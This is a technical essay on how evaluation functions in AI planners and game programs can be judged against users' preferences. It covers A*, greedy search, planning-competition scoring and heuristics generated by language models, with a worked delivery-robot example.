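# Heuristic evaluation functions in AI planners and how to judge them against preferences

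## Goals, evaluation functions and the 1991 objection

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a desired result. Tate's 1980s survey, *A Review of Knowledge-Based Planning Techniques*, lists planners for robot control, house building, naval logistics and the sequencing of the Voyager spacecraft's missions.

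Most planners work toward a goal, a condition that an outcome either satisfies or does not. Goals are easy to state and search with, but they cannot rank two plans that both succeed or two that both fail. Designers therefore often add an evaluation function, which assigns a number to a state, a partial plan or a finished plan so that the planner can choose among them. In 1991 Michael Wellman, of the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory, and Jon Doyle, of MIT, objected that designers were adding these functions without explaining what the numbers meant, and so could not tell whether the functions worked.

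### What goes into a planner

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a problem solver of the same name for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Classical planners since then have kept its three inputs: a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. The starting state is a set of logical formulas, for instance that the robot is at location a, box B is at b and box C is at c. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts it deletes and a list of facts it adds. Pushing a box from m to n requires that the robot and the box be at m; it deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n. The goal is also a formula, such as "box B is at a and box C is at a".

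STRIPS has solved the problem once it reaches a state description from which it can prove the goal formula. Here the robot can walk to b, push B to a, walk to c and push C to a. A plan in which the robot first walks around the building would also be a solution, and the problem statement doesn't rank one plan above the other.

In *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, Haddawy and Hanks (1998) call this the simple goal satisfaction model and explain why it has lasted. A planner can match the goal formula against the effects of its actions, pick out the actions that would make part of the formula true, and take their preconditions as new subgoals. The formula also limits how far ahead the planner has to look. A planner that has only a black box for telling which of two outcomes is better can do little except propose complete plans, work out everything each might lead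 to, discard the worse one and start again.

In the same paper, Haddawy and Hanks counted how common bare goals were. They found 67 papers in the proceedings of the 1992, 1994 and 1996 AI Planning Systems conferences that reported a planning algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify. Of these, 55 (about 82 percent) judged a plan by goal satisfaction alone. Eight of the other twelve used an extended goal model of the kind Haddawy and Hanks favour, which allows for things like deadlines, partial success and the cost of resources. The count appears in a footnote, covers only one conference series, and comes from two researchers with an alternative to offer, but the margin is wide enough that I doubt these limitations matter much.

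The count also covers only how success is defined, so a planner among the 55 can still use a numerical score to decide where to search next.

### Where a goal gives no basis for choice

Several plans may reach the goal. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, discuss the hungry monkey, an old exercise in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb up to get them. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas can differ in the time taken, the number and quality of the bananas, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many in which it has no bananas. A planner that checks only whether the monkey has bananas treats all outcomes with bananas alike, and an analyst who judges the result only by the goal will find nothing wrong with it.

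There may also be no plan that reaches the goal. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, a robot is told to fetch three books from the library, and to bring the other two if one is out on loan. The condition "all three books are here" is false whether the robot returns with two books or with none, so a planner with only that condition would not favor bringing two over bringing none.

Goals also handle uncertain and partial success poorly. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) uses the example of an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The robot's attempt to move to the next location might fail 10 percent of the time, so no fixed sequence of moves guarantees arrival, and a planner that accepts only guaranteed plans must reject them all. The laboratory's tidiness has five levels, so a goal of "tidy" requires a cut-off and ignores differences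 between levels on the same side of it.

An obvious repair for the uncertain case is to look for the plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Haddawy and Hanks worked out when this is enough. Suppose the person served places one fixed high value on every outcome that meets the goal and one fixed low value on every outcome that does not. A plan's average value is then

low + (high − low) × probability of success,

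and ranking plans by probability gives the same order as ranking them by average value. This is the only kind of valuation for which the match holds in general. To see why, let two successful outcomes differ in value. Compare a plan that is certain to produce the poorer one with a plan that very probably produces the better one and otherwise fails. If the chance of failure is small enough, the riskier plan has the higher average value, although its probability of success is lower. Anyone who maximises the probability of success is therefore assuming that the person cares about nothing else, including time, fuel and half-finished errands.

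### The numbers designers added

Early planners borrowed from game-playing programs. According to Tate, these planners rated intermediate states by their estimated "closeness" to a goal state, as the Graph Traverser program did. STRIPS used a similar function to choose which unfinished branch of the search to work on next. The function took into account the number of goals remaining, the number and types of predicates in them, and the complexity of the difference still to remove. Fikes and Nilsson list these factors in their account of the search strategy but do not say what quantity the factors are meant to estimate together.

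Other functions ranked whole plans. In *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (1977), Feldman and Robert Sproull gave the hungry monkey 200 points for eating and subtracted points for each step: 1 per unit of distance walked, 20 for climbing, 5 for consuming the bananas, and an additional amount for pushing the box. With four boxes in the room, the planner used the total to choose one. When a box might be cardboard and collapse, the planner weighted each result by its probability. Feldman and Sproull openly presented these numbers as utilities, and they described the scores in game-playing programs as "(ad hoc)" utility models. Wellman and Doyle made the same complaint about planners in 1991.

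The 1990s planner UCPOP shows what can go wrong when it is unclear what a score measures. UCPOP started from a nearly empty plan and refined it piece by piece. By default, it chose which partial plan to refine by adding up three counts: the steps in the plan, the preconditions that no step yet established, and the "threats", places where one step might undo what another relied on. Gerevini and Schubert (1996), in *Accelerating Partial-Order Planners*, asked what each count could estimate and found no good answer for threats, because a finished plan contains none and a single decision about the order of steps can remove many at once.

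Dropping that term cut the time for one version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle from 204.5 seconds to 0.97. On two families of artificial problems, the same change made the planner slower, from 0.67 to 1.36 seconds in one and from 1.32 to 2.08 in the other. UCPOP's default was never a recommended setting, so this is not a serious criticism of UCPOP. But a designer who had tested only on the artificial problems would have kept the term without learning how much it slowed the planner on the puzzle.

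### Wellman and Doyle's objection

Wellman and Doyle (1991) accept that planners need more than goals, but they object that evaluation functions are used ad hoc and "lack the semantic justification needed to evaluate their true efficacy". A semantic justification is an account of which preferences over results a function's values express. Without one, a designer can observe that the planner runs faster or returns shorter plans, but cannot tell whether the user would have chosen those plans, because nothing ties the numbers to what the user wants.

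A year later Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, described the typical scheme in more detail. The designer assigns an achievement value to each goal, a cost to each action and a penalty that grows with the distance from a goal, and the planner scores a plan by subtracting the costs and penalties from the values. They accept that this may perform reasonably in a particular system. But the numbers typically have no precise meaning, so the designer cannot judge whether they are coherent, suit a different domain or justify the planner's choices. For example, if a delivered parcel scores 10 in no defined unit, the designer cannot tell whether 12 would have been a mistake.

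The second part of the objection is that preferences are more basic than goals. Wellman and Doyle start from preferences over the possible results of a plan and treat a goal as a useful approximation to them, defining it as a condition preferred to its opposite, other things being equal. They reject the idea of a separate "optimizing" phase. On a common view that includes such a phase, the goal states what matters, and the evaluation function only picks the plan that uses the fewest resources among those that succeed. A planner that discards every plan short of the goal before it starts optimizing can never find one that falls slightly short but uses far fewer resources. If goals are approximations, they also need checking against preferences, just as the scores do.

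One could reply that goals need no such foundation. Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that decision makers settle for results that are good enough, and on his account a goal is just the level at which they stop looking. Wellman and Doyle answer that this level must still bear some relation to the person's preferences, and that their theory gives conditions the relation must meet. A more practical reply is that full utility functions take a lot of work to write down and a lot of computation to use. Wellman and Doyle largely concede this, and they want to keep goals because they help with search, while still judging them against preferences.

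The objection applies to some systems of the period more than others, and it does not establish that any given function chooses badly. Fox, Allen and colleagues (1983), in *ISIS*, described a scheduler for a turbine-blade plant. They treated its targets for due dates, inventory and production levels as approximations to profit, and admitted that most of the costs involved could only be estimated. That interpretation is rough, but it gives a reader much more to check than a function like the one in STRIPS does.

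### Outcomes, preferences and utility

Wellman and Doyle take their standard from decision theory, which starts from outcomes. An outcome is everything that results from carrying out a plan and matters to the person served; for the monkey, it would include the slip on the peel. A preference order ranks outcomes by desirability. In the standard theory the order is complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good, though weaker versions leave some pairs unranked.

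A utility function represents a preference order in numbers, with a higher number for a more desirable outcome. When each plan has one certain result, only the order of the numbers matters, and any transformation that preserves the order leads to the same choices. Under uncertainty the sizes of the gaps matter as well. Plans are then compared by expected utility, the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

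EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome).

The only changes to U that are sure to leave every such comparison intact are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one.

An evaluation function can be any rule its designer found convenient. It can look identical to a utility function when written down, but only a utility function has to agree with somebody's preferences.

### A delivery example

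Suppose a delivery robot has two goals, medicine delivered and mail delivered, and the only other attribute anyone cares about is fuel. Four plans are available, and the result of each is certain. The planner scores them with

E = 10 × goals achieved − fuel,

which is the values-minus-costs scheme in its simplest form. The user's utility, which the planner does not know, is

U = 60 for medicine + 10 for mail − 2 × fuel.

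| Plan | Delivers | Fuel | E | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | medicine only | 4 | 6 | 52 |
| B | mail only | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| C | medicine and mail | 12 | 8 | 46 |
| D | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner picks B, but the user wanted A, so the user gets a utility of 8 when 52 was available. This shortfall is called regret. A planner with no evaluation function, looking only for a plan that achieves both goals, would have picked C, which is also wrong but causes much less regret. If the tank held only 10 units of fuel, C would be impossible, and the goal alone would give no reason to prefer A to B, or either of them to doing nothing.

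The scores 9 and 52 are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly, but we can compare the most fuel each formula allows for a delivery. Under E, the limit is 10 units for either delivery. The user would use up to 30 units to deliver the medicine but only 5 to deliver the mail. Going from B to C adds the medicine for 11 more units, which is slightly over the limit under E but well within the user's. Going from A to C adds the mail for 8 more units, which is within the limit under E, but the user would refuse it.

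Uncertainty would also change the user's ranking. If plan A had a one-in-ten chance of using its fuel and failing to deliver the medicine, its expected utility would be 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × (−8) = 46, equal to the utility of plan C if C were certain to succeed.

The planner's output would not reveal the mistake, because Plan B achieves one of the goals, uses hardly any fuel and has the highest score of the four.

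## Finding out which decisions the function makes

In the delivery example, the score E led the planner to choose plan B, and the user lost 44 points of utility. The same formula might do no harm in another planner, because the damage depends on how the planner uses the score. Some planners use it only to choose where to search next, and a separate cost measure determines which plan is best. Others stop at the first plan the score leads them to. In the example, the planner uses the score to rank finished plans, so nothing else in the program can correct a bad score. The formula alone doesn't show how the planner uses the score, so one has to look at the search procedure around it.

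### When the function only orders the search

Suppose the delivery robot can take the medicine to the ward by two routes. The corridor route uses 1 unit of fuel to reach a corridor door and 5 more from there, for a total of 6. The lift route, which is plan A, uses 2 units to reach a lift and 2 more from there, for a total of 4.

A\*, a search method from 1968, keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored. For each state it adds two numbers: g, the lowest known cost of reaching it from the start, and h, an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. Planning researchers call h a heuristic. A\* takes the state with the lowest g + h off the list, works out which states each possible action leads to, adds them to the list and repeats. It stops when the state it takes off the list satisfies the goal.

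Suppose the estimate is 1 at the door and 2 at the lift. The totals are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, so A\* explores the door first and finds a route to the ward with a total of 6. It then explores the lift, which is still on the list with a total of 4, and finds and returns a route with a total of 4. The estimate at the door was far below the true figure of 5, but the error added only one unnecessary step.

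This works whenever the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never exceeds the cost-to-go, which is the true cost of the cheapest way from a state to the goal. Suppose A\* were about to return a plan that is not the cheapest. Some state on the cheapest plan would still be on the list, with its correct g. Its h is no more than the true remaining cost, so its g + h is at most the cost of the cheapest plan, which is less than the total for the plan A\* was about to return. A\* would therefore have taken this state first. The argument uses no other property of h, so an estimate of zero everywhere gives a plan of the same cost, only more slowly. An overestimate can break the guarantee. If the estimate at the lift were 5, the total there would be 7, and A\* would return the corridor route at 6.

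Testing cannot show that a heuristic is admissible, because admissibility has to hold in every state of every task, including tasks much larger than the tested ones. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write heuristics as code, together with proofs that the proof checker Lean verified. Each proof shows that the estimate is zero at every goal state and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. These two conditions guarantee admissibility, because along any plan the estimate falls by at most the plan's total cost and ends at zero, so it cannot have started higher than that total.

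In one benchmark, a lift carries passengers, and every action has a cost of one. The heuristic adds two for each waiting passenger (who must board and leave), one for each passenger aboard, and one for each other floor the lift must still visit. No action reduces this total by more than one.

Pereira and colleagues ran five planner configurations on 1,170 tasks, with heuristics that ranged from nearly uninformative to quite elaborate. Each configuration solved between 162 and 348 tasks, but when more than one solved the same task, their plans had the same cost, as the theory predicts.

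The estimate can still affect which plan A\* returns when several tie as optimal. For example, plan C totals 12 units in either order, but a user who wanted the medicine early would care which order the robot followed. The estimate also affects how fast the search runs, and therefore whether it finds a plan at all. Even the best configuration left 822 of the 1,170 tasks unsolved.

### The guarantee covers only the stated cost

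"Cheapest" means cheapest by the cost measure in the problem file. If a designer tells the delivery planner to minimise fuel subject to delivering something, A\* with a perfect estimate returns plan B, which uses 1 unit. That plan correctly solves the problem as stated, but leaves the user no better off than under E. The heuristic isn't at fault. Fuel and the goal of delivering something are both proxies, which stand in for what the user really wants.

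Pereira and colleagues make the same point in their ethics statement. Their guarantees "refer to the PDDL model" (PDDL is the standard language for describing planning problems), and an inaccurate model can still produce unsafe or suboptimal plans in the real system. Every action in their experiments costs one, so an optimal plan is the one with the fewest actions, and a delivery robot that planned this way would ignore fuel.

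### When the function settles which plan comes first

Greedy best-first search leaves out g. It explores the state with the lowest estimate and stops at the first goal state it picks. With the same estimates as before, 1 at the door and 2 at the lift, it goes to the door, then straight to the ward, and returns the corridor route without exploring the lift. The user gets 60 − 12 = 48 instead of 52. The estimate is still admissible and did no harm in A\*, but here it causes a regret of 4.

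Designers accept this because greedy search often finds some plan on tasks too large for A\*. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write heuristics for greedy search and told them in the prompt that the function did not need to be admissible. They also note that the search algorithm produces only correct plans, and that the heuristic "only influences how efficiently such a solution is found".

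That is right about correctness, since every plan returned reaches the goal. But the heuristic also influences which plan is returned, as their own results show. They compared functions written by the model DeepSeek R1 with FF, a widely used heuristic that estimates cost by solving an easier version of the task in which actions never make a fact false. On block-stacking tasks, the R1 functions gave consistently shorter plans. On passenger-lift tasks, the R1 functions' plans grew longer than FF's as the tasks got larger. FF never produced a plan of more than 800 steps, while the R1 functions produced several of up to 1,500. Some of that gap may be due to harder tasks, because the R1 functions solved 90 lift tasks and FF solved only 74.

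### When the function acts as the objective

The score E in the delivery example is itself the objective, with no separate cost measure. Feldman and Sproull's points for the hungry monkey worked the same way. If E ranks the wrong plan first, even a perfect search will return the wrong plan.

A function can also become the objective because search has to stop early. A chess program usually cannot follow a game to its end, so it looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches instead of playing out the rest of the game, and picks the move that leads to the best score it can secure. Suppose the delivery planner can likewise look only one delivery ahead. It compares 6 for the medicine with 9 for the mail and sends the robot to deliver the mail. Delivering the medicine as well would then lower the score from 9 to 8, so the robot stops.

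On tasks small enough to search completely, a simple way to tell the jobs apart is to set the function to zero everywhere and run the planner again. If only the running time changes, or the planner returns a different plan of equal cost, the function was probably just ordering the search. A change in plan cost suggests that it was steering the planner toward a particular plan. If the planner can no longer rank finished plans at all, the function was the objective. One function may have more than one of these jobs in a system, so the check has to cover each place where the planner calls it.

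### How researchers score planners

Researchers usually judge a heuristic by running a planner with it. They count the tasks the planner solves within a time limit (its coverage) and the states it expands, or explores, and they may compare the cost of its plans with the best known cost. Some also measure rank correlation, which is how closely the order of the heuristic's estimates matches the order of the true costs.

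The International Planning Competition, which has run since 1998, has made several of these measures standard. The numeric tracks of the 2026 International Planning Competition have optimal, satisficing and agile divisions, and define an optimal plan as one with the smallest sum of action costs. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, give the scoring rules for the same three divisions of the 2023 classical track:

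| Division | Time limit | Score for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 30 minutes | 1 for an optimal solution, otherwise 0 |
| Satisficing | 30 minutes | C\*/C, where C is the cost of the planner's best plan and C\* that of a reference plan; 0 if unsolved |
| Agile | 5 minutes | 1 if solved within a second, then 1 − log(T)/log(300) for T seconds; 0 if unsolved |

A plan with twice the cost of the reference plan scores 0.5 in the satisficing division. In the agile division, a planner scores 0.5 for finding any plan in about 17 seconds, regardless of the plan's cost.

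These rules have changed. *Planner Museum* (Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2004 and 2006 competitions counted the domains (families of related tasks) in which a planner beat all its rivals. In 2008, the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for satisficing planners rewarded plan quality and ignored running time within the 30-minute limit. The agile division, introduced in 2014, rewards speed and ignores plan quality. Designers respond to the rules. For example, the designers of DecStar, which won the 2023 agile division according to *Planner Museum*, gave up one kind of guidance to make it compute faster, and it solved fewer tasks in some domains as a result.

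The choice of tasks also affects the scores. In the 2023 optimal division, 11 of the 22 competitors had poor or no support for actions whose effects depend on the circumstances. This greatly lowered their scores, because one of the seven domains, a Rubik's Cube, required such actions. Taitler and colleagues call the overall scores "necessarily biased" by the selection of domains and advise against treating the winners as the state of the art.

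### Heuristics written by language models

Recent work on machine-written heuristics relies heavily on these measures. Corrêa and colleagues gave a model the description of a domain, two sample tasks and two worked examples from other domains, and asked for a heuristic in Python. They did this 25 times per domain, ran all the candidates on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most, breaking ties by speed. The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks in the block-stacking domain, compared with 29 in training. Within the same Python planner, the functions R1 wrote solved 373 of 720 tasks and FF solved 243. The R1 functions also solved more tasks than any hand-designed heuristic tested in a much faster C++ planner, and more than a specialised learning method, which solved 371.

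In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) looked for functions that would work in any domain. In each run, language models rewrote C++ heuristics 320 times, and a program kept the better ones. Each candidate's grade on 100 training tasks was one quarter coverage and three quarters speed. Gestrin and Seipp then compared the resulting heuristics with 19 existing ones on eight other domains.

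| Work | Search | Tasks solved | Best hand-designed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | greedy | 373 of 720 | 324 |
| Gestrin and Seipp | greedy | 368 of 720 | 352 |
| Pereira and colleagues | A\* | 281 of 900 | 221 |

The table's rows cannot be compared because the third set of runs had five minutes per task instead of thirty and had to find optimal plans. The table also leaves out three new domains that Pereira and colleagues built so that the model could not have seen them in training. On those domains, their planner solved 67 of 270 tasks and its rival solved 51. Their largest gain came from one competition domain, where the heuristic recognises states from which the goal cannot be reached. Without that domain, their planner still led by 209 to 191.

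Neither greedy-search project used plan cost to choose its heuristic. This may not have mattered much, because plan quality and speed can be correlated. The 2023 learning track supplied the test tasks for both projects, and its quality and speed scores ranked the entrants identically, according to the International Planning Competition's *IPC 2023* summary. But the passenger-lift plans show that quality and speed can also diverge.

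A designer who wants a guarantee can't rely on instructions to the model alone. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026), which concerns planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, prompts the model for two or three admissible lower bounds and takes the largest, which is still a lower bound. The same prompt then requests tie-breaking penalties in some domains, and adding a penalty can raise the estimate above the true cost.

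### Is good performance enough?

Many planning researchers would say that Wellman and Doyle's demand for a semantic justification is misplaced here. A search aid needs to produce results, and it can do so even if no one can say what its numbers mean. This argument is almost impossible to rebut for A\* with an admissible estimate, because the estimate cannot increase the plan's cost.

The results in Gestrin and Seipp extend the case to greedy search, where a clear meaning was a poor guide to usefulness. An old heuristic, h-max, which provably never overestimates, solved 153 of the 720 tasks, while a count of unmet goals solved 334. A planner using FF, which solves an easier problem approximately, solved 350 tasks, and one using the exact cost of that easier problem solved 214, although the exact cost seems better founded. One of the evolved functions solved 333, although Gestrin and Seipp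 found its principle "difficult to parse". Greedy search puts heuristics designed for optimal planning at a disadvantage, as they acknowledge, and exact values take longer to compute. Even so, a designer choosing a function for greedy search would do better to consult these results than to pick the function with the clearest interpretation.

But all of these scores take the goal and the cost measure as given. Suppose a competition included the delivery problem, with "deliver something" as the goal and fuel as the cost. The reference plan would be B, which uses 1 unit. In the satisficing division, a planner would score 1 for returning B, 0.25 for A and about 0.08 for C, but the user's utilities for these plans are 8, 52 and 46 respectively. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the score more precise, but it still wouldn't measure what the user prefers.

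Benchmark designers also choose cost measures for reasons unrelated to any user. Lequen and colleagues removed action costs from their tasks so that older planners could run on them, which is sensible for comparing planners across 28 years but makes the plans less informative about quality. A task can also describe the world incorrectly without affecting the scores. The checks that Pereira and colleagues run before each search exposed an error in one of the competition's training tasks, which listed a tile as clear while a robot was standing on it. A plan that drove a second robot onto that tile would have counted as valid.

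Performance testing seems to be enough for a heuristic that only orders the search, because getting the cost measure right is a separate job. The designer should check the goal and the cost measure against the user's preferences and use benchmarks to test the heuristic. In greedy search, the benchmarks also need to report plan cost, because the heuristic affects it. Performance testing is not enough when the function is itself the objective, since there is then no separate cost measure to check. For example, if a benchmark graded the delivery planner by E, plan B would get full marks.

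## Finding out what the function estimates

A designer who knows which decisions a function affects still needs to know which quantity it is supposed to estimate in order to measure its error. A score of 5 may be too low as an estimate of the fuel needed to finish but too high as an estimate of the number of actions left.

It is hard to tell from a heuristic's formula what the function estimates. *Potential Heuristics as Real-Valued Multilinear Polynomials* (2026) uses a very small planning task, a two-digit binary counter that starts at 00 and has to reach 11 in steps of one. With x and y as the two digits, one heuristic is 3 − 2x − y and another is 2(1 − x) + (1 − y). These are the same function, although the first formula seems to reward progress and the second to penalise what is missing. Both give 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the four states, which is exactly the number of steps left, but a designer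 has to work out the number of steps separately and compare to learn this.

Researchers have made five main proposals for what an evaluation function might estimate.

### The cost of finishing

In planning, a heuristic function usually estimates the cost-to-go. A planner can't compute this exactly without solving the task, so it solves an easier version and uses the cost of that solution as its estimate. The most common simplification, used by FF, is the delete relaxation, in which no action makes a fact false.

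Suppose the delivery robot can carry only one item at a time and must start each delivery from the depot.

| Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver medicine | robot at depot | medicine delivered, robot at ward | robot at depot | 4 |
| Deliver mail | robot at depot | mail delivered, robot at office | robot at depot | 1 |
| Return from ward | robot at ward | robot at depot | robot at ward | 7 |
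| Return from office | robot at office | robot at depot | robot at office | 7 |

Delivering both items costs 4 + 7 + 1 = 12, the figure for plan C. If we ignore the "Deletes" column, the robot is at the ward after delivering the medicine but also still at the depot, so it can deliver the mail without going back. This relaxed plan costs 4 + 1 = 5, which is the planner's estimate for the starting state. Helmert (2026), in *Automated Planning*, uses the term "optimal relaxation heuristic", written h+, for the cost of the cheapest relaxed plan from a state.

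This estimate is never higher than the true cost, because every real plan also works in the relaxed task. The textbook chapter *Delete relaxation* explains that relaxed actions never require a fact to be false, so extra true facts cannot prevent an action from being applied.

Finding an optimal relaxed plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in time polynomial in the size of the task. Planners therefore approximate it, and Rintanen's *Unified Definition of Heuristics for Classical Planning* compares three ways of doing so. A planner can make a separate estimate for each goal and take the largest, which assumes that the work for the hardest goal also achieves all the others. It can add the estimates, which assumes that the goals share no work. Or it can construct a relaxed plan, not necessarily an optimal one, and count its actions. The FF planner, which did best among the automatic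 planners at a 2000 competition, uses a relaxed plan.

Hoffmann and Nebel (2011), in *The FF Planning System*, give a three-action example of the difference. One action makes a fact P true, and two others each need P and achieve a different goal. Each goal is two steps away, so the sum is 4, but three actions are enough because both goals share the step that achieves P. In Rintanen's more extreme example, a single action achieves three goals at once.

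| Task | Largest | Sum | Relaxed plan | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals that share a step | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| One action that achieves three goals | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Medicine and mail (fuel) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 12 |

All three methods are badly wrong on the delivery task because they start from the relaxation, which leaves out the trip back to the depot.

On small tasks, it is easy to test whether the function estimates cost-to-go, because the designer can solve the task from every state and compare the true costs with the estimates. For the delivery robot, the estimate is 5 at the start, where the true cost is 12. It is 8 after the medicine delivery and 11 after the mail delivery, and both match the true costs. The estimate rises whichever delivery the robot makes first, so a search that only moves to states with lower estimates would never leave the depot.

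Hoffmann (2011), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, studied how often such traps occur. He proved properties of h+ that hold for tasks of any size in 30 benchmark domains, including all those from the first four planning competitions. In 24 of the domains, the relaxation never hides a dead end, a state from which the goal cannot be reached. In 17 of those 24, the number of steps needed to escape a trap has a limit that does not grow with the task, and 13 of the 17 have no such traps at all. In 12 of the 17, there is also a fixed limit on the number of steps needed to escape a flat region, where every nearby state has the same estimate. FF's search looks outward from its current state until it finds a better one, so on these 12 domains it would finish in polynomial time if it had the exact h+.

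FF uses an approximation of h+. Hoffmann proved that the approximation treats dead ends exactly as h+ does, and in his experiments it kept most of the other properties in many domains. These results explain why the relaxation worked well on the benchmarks of the time, but they don't show that the relaxation suits a new domain. Hoffmann also tried to detect the favourable properties automatically, but by his own account his first attempt was not very successful.

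The relaxation is least accurate for resources that get used up. Suppose the robot has 10 units of fuel and must deliver both items. The real task is impossible, but in the relaxed task burning fuel doesn't reduce the supply, so the estimate is still 5. The same problem occurs in the Spanner domain, where a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners that can each tighten one nut. In the relaxed task a spanner can be reused, so a worker who arrives with one spanner and faces three loose nuts appears to be three actions from finishing. The heuristic that Pereira and colleagues obtained from a language model counts the spanners the worker has and can still reach. If there are fewer spanners than loose nuts, the planner abandons the state. Otherwise the estimate is the number of loose nuts, plus the number of spanners still to collect, plus the distance to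 the gate.

### A value that stays constant along the solution

Comparing an estimate with the true cost-to-go requires solving the task, which the estimate is meant to avoid. In *A Unified Theory of Heuristic Evaluation Functions and Its Application to Learning* (1986), Jens Christensen and Richard Korf suggested a more local standard for both puzzles and two-player games. On their account, a useful function determines the outcome of a search, giving the actual result in a finished state, and its value stays the same along a solution path.

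In a planning task, the cost so far plus the estimated cost remaining should stay constant. With perfect estimates, the totals along the cheapest plan for both deliveries are 0 + 12, 4 + 8, 11 + 1 and 12 + 0. With the relaxed estimates, they are 5, 12, 12 and 12. The jump after the first action shows that the starting estimate was 7 too low. A designer can find this error by looking one step ahead, without knowing the true cost in advance.

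The same test works in chess. A program can score a position directly or derive a value for it from lookahead. If the function were perfect, the two values would agree. Christensen and Korf used the disagreement for learning. They scored a position by the pieces on the board, with a weight for each type, and used regression to find weights that brought the direct scores close to the lookahead values. This produced relative weights for the pieces without an expert having to supply them.

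When every action has a positive cost, this standard is equivalent to cost-to-go. If the estimate is zero at the goal, and in every other state equals the cost of the best next action plus the estimate after that action, it must equal the true cost of reaching the goal. Pereira and colleagues prove admissibility using a weaker version of these two conditions, which allows the estimate to be too low but not too high.

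Constancy alone proves very little, though. A chess function that gives every piece a weight of zero has the same value before and after any search that stops before the game ends. And if a set of weights passes the test, doubling all of them gives another set that passes. Only the results of finished games can rule these functions out, and a search from the middle of a game rarely gets that far. Someone must also have decided what those results are worth, such as how a draw compares with a win, and the two conditions don't determine that.

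### The average result of random play

Many game researchers thought an evaluation function should estimate the minimax value, which is the result of a position if both sides play perfectly from there on. In 1987 Abramson and Korf, in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, objected that nobody can check such an estimate in a serious game, because finding the true value means searching every possible continuation. Playing two programs against each other doesn't test the evaluation function alone, because the result also depends on how far each program looks ahead and how it combines the scores it finds.

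They proposed a different target, the average result if both sides choose their moves at random:

value = Σ P(ending) × V(ending).

V is the payoff at an ending. P is the probability of reaching it, which is the product of 1/(number of legal moves) for each position on the way. Suppose a player has two moves. One wins immediately, and the other gives the opponent two replies, one leading to a win for the player and the other to a loss. The three endings have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the value is 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75.

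Abramson and Korf defend the seemingly strange assumption of random play on two grounds. They argue that a program applies its evaluation function where it stops looking ahead and has no further information about the moves to come, and that even a random player should win more often from a strong position than from a weak one. They regarded the idea's usefulness as an empirical question and ran three sets of experiments to test it.

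The first used games small enough to search completely or in large part, namely 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe and 4-by-4 and 6-by-6 Othello, a disc-flipping game. Abramson and Korf calculated exact averages and checked how often the move with the best average was also the best move under perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, choosing by average was wrong about one-sixth as often as a standard function that counts open lines. In Othello, it was wrong about one-third as often as a function that gives each square a weight.

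For the second set they used full-sized Othello and had to estimate the averages from random games. The program sampled 16 endings and kept doubling the sample until two successive estimates agreed, which took at most 1,024 endings. Neither program looked ahead. The sampling program beat the weighted-squares program by 48 games to 2 and finished with 1,973 discs to 894. It sometimes needed an hour for a move, while its opponent never needed more than two seconds. Abramson and Korf acknowledge that the time difference and the modest opponent skew the result, so the score is weak evidence of how well the method would play Othello. It does show that the averages contain information about the game, since the program used only the rules and the winner of each sampled game.

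The third set of experiments dealt with the time that sampling takes. Abramson and Korf used regression to find square weights that reproduced the sampled averages, which gave them functions as fast as the hand-designed ones. Two learned functions and two expert ones then played a tournament, with 400 games for each pair and lookahead of zero to three moves. None was clearly better than the others. An analysis of the margins put them within 35 rating points of each other, while about 200 points separate one class of player from the next. Abramson and Korf also had each of the four play a function with random weights to check that the weights mattered, and the random functions won almost no games.

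Abramson and Korf then trained a fifth function to predict the average margin in discs instead of the average of wins and losses. They changed only V, the value placed on endings, and kept the same learning method and board features. The new function was rated 25 to 85 points above the other four. So the choice of V affects how well the function plays, and the expected-outcome model takes V as given.

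Because the target is an average, anyone can test an estimate of it by playing more random games. But an accurate estimate doesn't guarantee good moves. If nine of the opponent's ten replies lose and one wins, the position is worth 0.9 under random play and 0 against a competent player. Abramson and Korf warn against relying on the averages late in a game, when few endings remain. The model also fits planning rather poorly. In a task that needs fifty correct actions in a row, almost every random continuation fails, so the average is close to zero nearly everywhere.

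### The probability of reaching the goal

A chess program doesn't face random opponents, so its evaluation function would more naturally estimate the chance of winning against the kind of play the program will meet. Wellman and Doyle accept this reading for games like chess. They say that two values may be enough to describe how a game ends, but that a program still needs intermediate values to control its search, and that these should be probabilities of achieving the goal. They credit the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote *A Five-Year Plan for Automatic Chess* in the 1960s.

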